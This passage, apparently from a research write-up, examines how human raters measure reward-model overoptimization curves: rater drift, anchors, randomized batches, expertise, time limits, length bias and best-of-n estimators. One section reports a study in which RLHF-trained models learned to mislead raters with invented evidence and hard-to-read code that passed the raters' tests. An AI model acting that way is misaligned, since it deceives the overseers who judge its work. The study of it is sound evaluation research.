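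If every proxy's curve has the same form and a similar peak, a researcher can test the formula by adding up the contrasts from all the curves. The researcher can then spread the 9,500 judgments over three or five curves with no loss of power.

These figures assume that raters can judge a model at twice the peak distance on every curve. Larger proxies move the peak outward, and once the peak is at n = 64, twice that distance is out of reach for best-of-n. Human raters could then check the trend only among proxies small enough to peak early. Very small proxies are also unsuitable. Gao and colleagues excluded two models below 3 million parameters because they were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. A human study would need to fix its rule for such exclusions before seeing any ratings, since dropping a curve that doesn't fit afterwards can make almost any trend look smooth.

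## Can rater drift bend the curve?

Rater drift is a change over time in the standards raters apply. If raters judge the checkpoints (saved versions of the model, from lightly to heavily optimized) in training order, any drift becomes part of the curve's slope. It can move a peak, hide one, or create one where quality never fell. Collecting more judgments in the same order only measures the distorted curve more precisely.

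### How raters change

Raters' criteria can shift as they gain experience. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026), two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. One reported that reading so many had made them more discerning about some uses. Raters who read hundreds of answers from heavily optimized models may likewise grow tired of those models' mannerisms. The share of a category in a sample can also change how readily people apply the label, so the researchers kept some older papers in the second batch.

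A rater who becomes stricter about everything marks both answers down and still prefers the same one. Drift changes a win rate only if it favors one kind of answer. Studies of essay grading mostly measure general strictness, so their results show how stable raters are but can't be converted directly into points of win rate.

Individual raters did drift in those studies. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022), ten raters graded the same 134 student essays over four days, each in a random order. Six stayed nearly constant, two became slightly stricter, one became more lenient over the first three days, and one changed every day, by up to about 0.4 standard deviations of student ability. But the ten raters' average moved by only about 0.05 standard deviations, because the individual changes largely cancelled. In *Real-time feedback on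 rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001), essay raters drifted towards the mean over five periods.

Over longer periods the evidence is mixed. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and concludes that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's behavior is hard to predict from another's. But Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* puts the cumulative effect of drift at less than one point on test scales 432 to 582 points wide. Some essay scores became stricter and others more lenient.

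Fatigue can also change judgments within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 small images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves, but nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.

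Harder work may tire people more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If preference raters' error rate rose by the same 11 points, from the 17% estimated earlier for the summarization data, a measured margin of 15 points would shrink to 10. Errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so fatigue flattens the curve most where the gain is largest.

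Turnover changes the pool's standards even if no individual rater's standards do. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers during the project and fired the lowest-performing ones. If raters' personal win rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, replacing half of a team of ten between two batches would typically shift the team's average by about 1.6 points, however many judgments each person makes.

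Drift distorts results most when raters share it, because averaging does not cancel it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions, such as repeated exposure to distressing material, could push many raters' preferences the same way. They propose a way to audit preference data for this effect but do not test whether it exists. In their calculation, if a fraction f of judgments comes from raters whose changed state moves their preferences by δ, the overall preference moves by fδ. With illustrative values of f = 20% and δ = 15 points, the shift is 3 points, which is a fifth of the worked curve's peak gain and does not shrink as the sample grows.

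Their framework also lists signs to look for:

- preferences that change with time on task or calendar date;
- several raters changing together, for example after a new set of instructions;
- changes concentrated on sensitive topics.

Checking for the first two signs requires timestamps and rater identifiers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available datasets don't reliably include the identifiers. A study of overoptimization should record both, along with the order in which each rater saw the items.

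### How drift becomes part of the slope

Suppose raters judge one checkpoint a week for five weeks, in training order, always against the starting model. Each week after the first, their standards shift 2 points against the optimized model's answers. By the fifth week the drift is 8 points, more than half of the 15-point peak gain. The table applies this drift to the best-of-n form of the worked curve and to a curve that rises the same way but levels off at 65% instead of falling.

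| Week | Distance | Falling curve, true | Falling curve, measured | Level curve, true | Level curve, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4d* | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 0.8d* | 64.4% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 1.2d* | 64.4% | 60.4% | 65% | 61% |
| 4 | 1.6d* | 59.6% | 53.6% | 65% | 59% |
| 5 | 2d* | 50% | 42% | 65% | 57% |

The level curve now appears to peak in the second week and then fall by 5.4 points. With about 1,800 judgments per checkpoint, a study would have a 90% chance of finding this false decline statistically significant.

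On the falling curve, the drift moves the apparent peak. Fitting the best-of-n formula to the measured values puts the peak at 0.87d* with a gain of 12.5 points. The fitted curve passes within 0.8 points of all five values, so the drift can't be detected from the residuals. The fit is close because a steady weekly drift is nearly proportional to distance when the checkpoints are evenly spaced, and therefore mainly changes the fitted α.

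Drift in the other direction hides the fall. If raters' preference for the optimized answers grew by 2 points a week, the model at 2d* would win 58% of its comparisons instead of 50%. The logarithmic form predicts 59.2% there, so a researcher testing the two formulas could easily choose the wrong one.

### What an anchor comparison can rule out

An anchor comparison is a fixed pair of models that raters judge again in every batch. Because the models don't change, a change in their win rate beyond chance means the raters or their working conditions have changed. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare their supervised model's summaries with the reference summaries in most batches. They found that the preference rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but gave no figures per batch.

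With 400 anchor judgments per batch, the standard error is 2.5 points for each win rate and 3.5 points for the difference between two batches. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore about plus or minus 7 points. Even if the two batches had identical win rates, the data would be compatible with a drift of about 7 points, nearly half the worked curve's peak gain.

An anchor of this size would detect the 8-point drift between the first and last weeks about 62% of the time, but a single week's 2-point drift only 9% of the time. Fitting a straight line through all five anchor results raises the chance of detecting the steady drift to 72%.

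Stiennon and colleagues may have done better than this, since their training data include 12,779 comparisons between the references and one of their supervised models. If all of these had served as anchors, spread evenly over ten batches, the interval for the difference between two batches would be about plus or minus 4 points. But the project went through several supervised models, and an anchor has to start again whenever a model in it changes.

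Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points takes about 4,800 anchor judgments per batch, or 24,000 over five batches. That would cost about $60,000 with general raters or $600,000 with specialists. Either way, it is more than twice the cost of the 9,500-judgment test between the two formulas.

Subtracting the anchor's change from the curve adds the anchor's own error. With 1,050 judgments per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 2.2 points. Correcting with 400 anchor judgments per batch raises it to 4.2 points, about the same as in an uncorrected study a quarter of the size. Small anchors can detect large drift but are too noisy to correct for it.

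Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reached a related conclusion about language-model judges. Li's system regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. Changes in the product under evaluation can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores points to the judge. The system correctly attributed a change of judge model in all 60 runs. Li also showed that the anchors must accumulate evidence faster than the main evaluation. Otherwise, the effect of a changed judge can be wrongly attributed to the product before the anchors reveal the change. In a human study, an anchor with fewer judgments than each checkpoint fails this requirement.

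Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every new observation produced a false alarm on 75% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed. Comparing each of four later batches with the first at the 5% level still gives at least one false alarm about 16% of the time.

The choice of anchor items can also create apparent drift. Testing programs have long checked for drift by having current raters rescore old papers, a practice examined in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022). *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives examples in which the way researchers select papers for rescoring alone determines whether raters seem stricter, more lenient or unchanged. The same could happen with preferences. Suppose raters agree with each other 72% of the time, and a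 researcher selects only pairs in which one rater preferred model A. A second rater will prefer A in about 72% of these pairs, which looks like a 28-point drop from the original 100%. A random sample of prompts avoids this problem.

An anchor also misses any drift that doesn't affect the two sources it compares. If raters grow tired of the mannerisms of heavily optimized answers, a comparison between a supervised model and human-written summaries may not change. A better anchor would include a heavily optimized model, but that model would have to exist by the first batch.

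### Mixing the checkpoints within each batch

Randomizing the order of judgments keeps rater drift from being mistaken for a difference between checkpoints. In every batch, raters judge equal numbers of answers from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. In the five-week example, each checkpoint's judgments then contain the same average drift of 4 points, so the drift cancels when checkpoints are compared. This takes no additional judgments, whereas 400 anchor judgments a week add 2,000 over the five weeks.

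Drift does not cancel out of the curve's height. By the first week's standards, every checkpoint's win rate against the starting model would be 4 points too low, and the measured peak gain would be 11 points instead of 15. The curve would still reflect the raters' average standards over the five weeks, even if drift affects some checkpoints more than others, because every checkpoint is judged by the same mixture of early and late standards.

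A researcher should also have each rater judge every checkpoint, in an order randomized separately for each rater. Fatigue within a session and differences in taste between raters then affect all checkpoints about equally. Turnover doesn't distort the comparisons either, since a rater who leaves after two weeks will have judged all the checkpoints during that time.

The drawback is that every checkpoint must exist before rating starts. This is a small burden for best-of-n, because a researcher can generate 64 answers per prompt in advance and reuse them for every smaller n. For reinforcement learning, all the training runs must finish first, so the researcher can't use early ratings to decide when to stop training or, as Stiennon and colleagues did, retrain the reward model on each batch of judgments.

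Mixing also conflicts with two-stage designs, which locate the peak more efficiently by using the first ratings to choose later checkpoints. A reasonable compromise is to randomize within each stage and have raters judge several first-stage checkpoints again in the second. Like any anchors, these repeated checkpoints link the two stages only as precisely as the number of judgments on them allows.

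Retraining raters on a shared set of examples may slow drift, whatever order they rate in. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays each, and calibration on the first day influenced their scoring for at least three scoring days. A weekly batch takes longer than that, so a second session in the middle of the week might help. The calibration should stay the same throughout the study, because stricter training in later weeks would change the raters' standards.

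### Estimating each rater's severity

Testing researchers often adjust for differences between raters with the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts a score from the ability of the person tested minus the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater. For comparisons with the starting model, a similar model would be:

log odds that the rater prefers checkpoint c = g_c + b_rt

Here g_c is the gain of checkpoint c, and b_rt is the leaning of rater r in batch t towards or against optimized answers. A simpler version gives each rater one constant leaning, and another gives each batch one leaning that all raters share. Only the version with a separate term for each rater in each batch can show which raters changed and when.

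That version has many terms and few judgments for each, so Uto assumes that a rater's severity in one period is close to their severity in the period before, and estimates separately how much each rater tends to change. In simulations with only two raters per essay, this reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28 standard deviations of ability.

No such model can separate rater drift from a checkpoint's gain if each checkpoint appears in only one batch. Lowering every rater's leaning in the fifth batch and raising the fifth checkpoint's gain by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The model needs checkpoints or anchors that appear in several batches, and its estimate of drift is only as precise as those links allow.

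The formula also assumes that a rater's leaning is the same for every checkpoint. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists the corresponding assumption as a weakness of common severity models, as well as the assumption that severity does not depend on rating order. A rater's view of one answer may depend on the answers before it.

With mixed batches, a researcher can check whether drift depends on the checkpoint by plotting each checkpoint's win rate over time. If drift affects all checkpoints equally, the lines should be roughly parallel. A formal version adds a term for batch multiplied by distance and tests whether its coefficient is zero, but this test has low power. With five checkpoints, five batches and 5,000 judgments, the 95% interval for the difference in drift between the least and most optimized checkpoints is about plus or minus 11 points. If the most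 optimized checkpoint drifted by 8 points and the least optimized by none, the test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

Asking raters to judge some items twice gives more direct evidence about individuals. Zamaraeva and colleagues showed each annotator 40 early items from each batch again, under new identifiers and mixed with the remaining items. In a later set, one annotator gave the same label to all ten repeated items. With only ten repeats, though, the annotator's true rate of changed labels could still be as high as 26%. The researchers also recalculated their main results within each batch. An overoptimization study with mixed batches can do the same without collecting more judgments.

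## Do expertise and time limits change which curve is measured?

Mixing the checkpoints keeps changes in raters' standards from distorting the comparison, but it can't correct a weakness that raters have throughout the study. In a human study, the gold reward is the average verdict of a particular group of people working under a particular time limit. Specialists with an hour per answer and crowd workers with two minutes may rank the same models differently, in which case each group has its own overoptimization curve with its own peak. Collecting more judgments from one group gives a more precise estimate of that group's curve, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the other group's curve.

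All these curves start at 50%, so any disagreement between the groups has to develop as optimization proceeds.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. On *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all its unit tests (small automatic checks), 34 on average.

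The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the reward depended on passing the two simplest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For APPS, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it.

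| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

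On about 100 questions per task, both versions gave wrong answers. If each answer received one judgment, the rise in the false positive rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The approval gains on QuALITY are less certain, at roughly 1.3 and 2.1 standard errors.

Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers in a control experiment, the false positive rate rose much less.

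### The dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, attributes much of the effect to flaws in the training. The code cut the QuALITY passages to 482 tokens, although they average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

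They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They did not rerun the task-specific setting or the human ratings.

The training also truncated about a third of the APPS problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the APPS result.

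Wen's team replied that truncation is common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because raters with limited time can't check a long reference text either. This fairly describes many labeling projects, but the original paper didn't mention this choice and presented its training as standard practice.

The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers after training, whatever caused the model to write them. It does leave doubt about how often ordinary training produces such answers. The evidence about the overoptimization curve is even weaker, because Wen and colleagues collected ratings for each model only before and after training, which can't show how the false positive rate changes with distance from the initial model.

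In the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 70.8% of the time when the pair came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 60.4% when it came from the optimized model. This is only a weak hint, because the difference has a standard error of about 6 points and optimized summaries may simply be more alike.

### A decline that raters miss

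To see how the curve would change if raters got worse at spotting bad answers as optimization continued, let the worked curve, in its best-of-n form, give the share of prompts on which the optimized model's answer is really better. Suppose that when it is better, raters miss this 17% of the time throughout, the error rate estimated earlier from the summarization data. When it is worse, suppose they wrongly prefer it 17% of the time at the start, and that this share rises steadily by 24 points, to 41%, at twice the peak distance. The 24-point rise comes from the QuALITY result, though that experiment measured approval of single answers instead of choices between two.

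| Distance | Really better | Worse answers that raters prefer | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5d* | 61.3% | 23% | 59.8% |
| d* | 65% | 29% | 64.1% |
| 1.5d* | 61.3% | 35% | 64.4% |
| 2d* | 50% | 41% | 62% |

The measured curve peaks at 1.29d* and then falls by only 2.7 points, although true quality falls by 15 points. Detecting a 2.7-point difference takes about 3,700 judgments, while 117 would be enough to detect the true decline. If the raters' false preferences rose by 37 points instead of 24, the measured curve would not fall at all within this range.

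Nothing in the data would reveal the problem, because the best-of-n formula still fits the measured values to within 0.7 points. But the fit puts the peak at 1.35d*, and by 2d* the measured win rate is 12 points too high. The contrast that separates the two formulas also shrinks from 3.75 points to 1.35, so the curve looks more like the logarithmic form than it should.

Ordinary carelessness is less harmful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless judgment as a coin flip. Coin flips, like a constant error rate, shrink every margin by the same proportion, so the peak stays at d*.

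### Does more time help?

Raters had three minutes on QuALITY, but a passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,800 words and takes about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. They had to search for the relevant part, and in the validation of *QuALITY*, people judged that 81% of the harder questions needed at least a long paragraph of context. Wen and colleagues list the fixed time limit and the similar skills of their raters as limitations, since they varied neither.

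Studies of other tasks give mixed evidence on whether extra time would help raters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. The pilot rounds of *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) compared limits of up to two minutes. Longer limits helped most when judges saw only the passage. When judges also saw arguments for the answers, the researchers concluded that reading time probably mattered little. That condition is closer to rating a model's answer, but two minutes may be too short to show what careful checking could achieve.

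How long raters choose to spend on a comparison is a poor guide to how a time limit would affect their judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared answers. Raters agreed more often on pairs where they reread an answer, and less often on pairs that took a long time to read. Hard pairs probably take longer to read and also cause more disagreement, so the second finding doesn't mean that extra time makes judgments worse.

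Removing the time limit doesn't make conditions uniform either, because some raters take much longer than others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. A study should therefore record the time spent on each judgment even when it sets no limit.

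With the cost assumptions used earlier, raising a general rater's time from 3 minutes to 15 increases the price of a judgment from about $2.50 to about $8, which multiplies the standard error by 1.8 at the same budget. The loss of precision is worthwhile if the extra time removes an error of 12 points, but not if it removes none. Researchers can test this by having raters judge the same pairs, from the most optimized model, under both time limits.

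### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

On general prompts, crowd workers and experts often disagree on single items but differ only slightly on average. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. This probably underestimates how often the groups disagree, because unanimous items tend to be easy. The two experts gave different verdicts on about half of all items.

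Experts and crowd workers still ranked the six models in the same order. Replacing experts with crowd workers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gap between two models changed with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, partly because of sampling noise. The worked curve falls by 3.75 points between the peak and 1.5d*, so changing the rater pool could hide much of that decline or almost double it.

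*Chatbot Arena* (2024) also compared its users' votes with expert labels. Users agreed with experts 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% between two experts. The paper attributes most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If heavily optimized models make more factual errors, the gap should widen along the curve.

For fiction, the choice of raters can reverse the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 readers from graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compare AI-written passages with passages by trained writers. The AI models imitated well-known authors, either from examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on an author's complete works. The win rates for writing quality below follow from the paper's odds ratios, which are the squares of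 the ordinary odds:

| Readers | AI win rate, prompting only | AI win rate, after fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | +31 points |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | +13 points |

Trained writers saw an improvement more than twice as large as general readers did, and only the trained writers thought the prompted models were worse than human writers. This example shows that two groups can disagree about both the height and the slope of a curve, although fine-tuning on books is not optimization against a reward model.

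The general readers' agreement on writing quality was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their average preference was still clear, because averaging thousands of judgments can give a precise estimate of even a weak shared taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found that lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly attributes conflicting verdicts on AI fiction to differences in how readers weight features of the text.

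Expert judgment is the better gold reward when answers can be factually wrong and experts are more likely to notice the errors. If the goal is to measure which story people enjoy, the intended readers are the right judges, and an expert panel would measure a different curve.

### A few expert judgments or many cheap ones?

Suppose the goal is to measure the expert verdict. Crowd judgments then have a bias equal to the difference between the crowd's and the experts' win rates with unlimited judgments. The typical total error is √(standard error² + bias²). At $25 for an expert judgment and $2.50 for a crowd judgment, the same budget buys ten times as many crowd judgments as expert judgments.

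| Budget per model | Expert judgments | Standard error | Crowd judgments | Standard error | Bias at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 100 | 5.0 points | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.7 points |
| $10,000 | 400 | 2.5 points | 4,000 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| $40,000 | 1,600 | 1.3 points | 16,000 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

If crowd workers have a bias of 1.9 points, the typical shift in Jha's data, they are the better choice at $10,000, with a total error of 2.1 points against 2.5 for experts. Large budgets, such as $40,000, favor experts because extra crowd judgments reduce only the standard error, which is already small, and can't bring the crowd's total error below 1.9 points.

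Which raters are the better choice also depends on the distance. In the example of the missed decline, the raters' measured win rate is 0.9 points too low at the peak, d*, but 12 points too high at 2d*. At every budget in the table, cheap raters would be the better choice at d* and the worse choice at 2d*.

Switching from crowd workers to experts partway along the curve would distort it just as rater drift does. A safer plan is to have the crowd judge every model and the experts compare two of them, one near the apparent peak and one far beyond it. The experts could find a decline that the crowd's curve doesn't show. If the true decline is 15 points, 117 expert judgments would give a 90% chance of detecting it, for about $3,500 at the higher prices of a small study.

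### Longer answers

Answers often get longer with optimization, which makes them slower to judge, and length itself can influence raters. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses, more than twice the three minutes assumed here for a short task. If answers double in length along the curve, a fixed time limit halves the time per word, so raters check the most optimized answers least carefully.

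Raters may also reward length itself. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be better, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. A reward model can exaggerate such a preference. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then had other labelers compare the edited versions with the originals. The labelers preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% when it was shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it 89.2% and 66.0% of the time. The model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, so optimizing against it would tend to produce longer summaries than people want.

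To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicted the labeler's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then used it to calculate the preference for each model when both summaries were equally long. This adjustment lowered the optimized models' win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

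The length correction is right if extra words sway raters without helping readers, but it removes real quality if those words carry information readers want, because the regression uses the same coefficient for useful detail and padding. Some of the length in these summaries was probably useful. Labelers found that the optimized models improved most on coverage, the amount of important information from the post, and a longer summary can cover more.

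A single coefficient for length is also a rough approximation. When the researchers related length to quality scores for news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale for the reference summaries and 1.28 points for those from one of the optimized models.

Correcting for length can move the peak of an overoptimization curve as well as lower it. Suppose answers lengthen steadily with distance, and the correction removes points in proportion to distance, with 5 removed at d*. The worked curve then peaks at 0.83d*, with a gain of 10.4 points instead of 15. If the extra length was useful, the correction has placed the peak 17% too early. If raters were instead rewarding padding, and this added 5 points at d* to a true gain of 15, again in proportion to distance, the uncorrected curve would peak at 1.17d*, with a gain of 20.4 points.

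Publishing both curves shows how much the choice between them matters, but not which is right. A direct test is to have editors cut the padding from a sample of long answers without removing information, and ask raters to compare each cut version with its original. If raters prefer the originals, they are rewarding length. Detecting a 5-point preference takes about 1,050 judgments. Stiennon and colleagues avoided part of the problem by limiting summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, and a study of other answers could also set a maximum length before optimization starts.

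## Can one set of human labels serve the whole curve?

The study designs described so far collect new human judgments at every point on the curve. With best-of-n, a researcher can sometimes avoid this, because the starting model writes every answer that best-of-n returns, whatever n is. Raters can judge one pool of the starting model's answers, and the researcher can then estimate the scores under stronger selection by giving more weight to answers with high proxy reward. This reweighting saves many judgments when selection is gentle, but the saving disappears when selection is strong, which is when overoptimization usually appears.

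### The best-of-n estimator

Nakano and colleagues measure best-of-n by drawing one pool of N answers per prompt, considering every possible subset of n answers, and averaging the quality of the answer with the highest proxy reward in each subset. This wastes fewer answers than the obvious method, which for best-of-8 draws eight new answers for each judgment, judges only the one with the highest proxy reward, and uses none of them to measure best-of-16.

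Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward in ascending order, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank N the highest. The answer at rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. It therefore wins C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Its weight in the average is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

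With a pool of four answers, the weights are:

| Rank by proxy reward | Best-of-1 | Best-of-2 | Best-of-3 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

Four answers form six possible pairs, and best-of-2 picks the higher-ranked answer in each. It never picks the lowest answer, and it picks the answers at ranks 2, 3 and 4 in one, two and three pairs respectively. Suppose raters compare each of the four answers with a fresh answer from the starting model and prefer only the ones at ranks 2 and 4. The estimated win rate of best-of-2 on this prompt is then 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%. Averaged over many prompts and pools, the estimate equals the true win rate.

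Nakano and colleagues took the quality scores from a second reward model. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator for every n below their maximum and took the scores from their gold model. Both groups could score the whole pool because they didn't have to pay for labels. A study with human raters has to pay for every answer they score, including answers that get almost no weight in the estimate.

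### How much a pool of judgments is worth

In the last column of the table, one answer gets all the weight. This happens for any pool size when n = N, so the estimate uses only one of the N answers that raters judged for each prompt.

Suppose raters judge 64 answers to each of 100 prompts, 6,400 judgments in all. If the judgments are independent, the precision at each n depends on the sum of the squared weights. The third column shows how many ordinary judgments of best-of-n answers would give the same precision.

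| n | KL (nats) | Equivalent judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,400 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4,760 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2,730 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1,420 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 680 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 300 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 100 | 5.0 |

If the researcher instead divided the 6,400 judgments equally among the six values of n from 2 to 64, and raters saw only the selected answers, each estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The pool is more precise than this up to n = 8 and less precise from n = 16.

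A simpler kind of reuse does better at large n. The researcher draws 64 answers in a fixed order, and raters judge the answer the reward model scores highest among the first 2, the first 4, and so on up to 64. Each time n doubles, the top-scoring answer stays the same half the time, and one judgment then counts for both values of n. On average, the six values of n need 3.5 judgments per prompt instead of 6. The same budget covers about 1,830 prompts, and the standard error is 1.2 percentage points at every n.

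This works because the values of n are close together. Points far enough apart to test the scaling formulas share very few winners. On a curve that peaks at n = 8, a model at twice the peak distance is best-of-335, and the best of the first 8 answers is the best of all 335 on only 2% of prompts. To distinguish the quadratic form from the logarithmic one with models at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the peak distance, raters would have to make about 37,000 judgments if they judged full pools of 335 answers, compared with 9,500 if they judged only the selected answers.

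In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that accuracy can fall when a reward model chooses among as many as n = 512 answers. They tested a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions with checkable answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Even with a very large pool of answers, about 256 judgments of randomly drawn answers give as much information about best-of-512 as one judgment of a best-of-512 answer.

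Labeling a whole pool has one advantage over labeling only the winners, because the labels work for any proxy. When a second reward model ranks the same answers differently, the researcher only has to recalculate the weights. Suppose a study compares five proxies at n = 2, 4 and 8, with the precision of 1,050 judgments at n = 8. Judging 16 answers to each of about 360 prompts takes 5,800 judgments and covers all five proxies. Judging only the winners takes up to 10,500, even if each proxy's three points share labels. Yu and colleagues also tested a selection rule that lowers the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones, and it kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at 81.1% at n = 512. Researchers could use a judged pool to compare that rule with ordinary best-of-n at small n without new labels.

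These figures leave out variation between prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and 100 prompts may not represent the full range of requests. Comparing each pooled answer with a different answer from the starting model removes one cause of this correlation, since a single weak reference answer would otherwise make the whole pool look good.

### Why a smooth curve proves less than it seems to

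Points on a curve that share labels also share errors. In the pool of 64, estimates at neighboring values of n in the table have correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. The estimated curve will look smooth even if the raters choose at random, because each point averages nearly the same judgments as the next.

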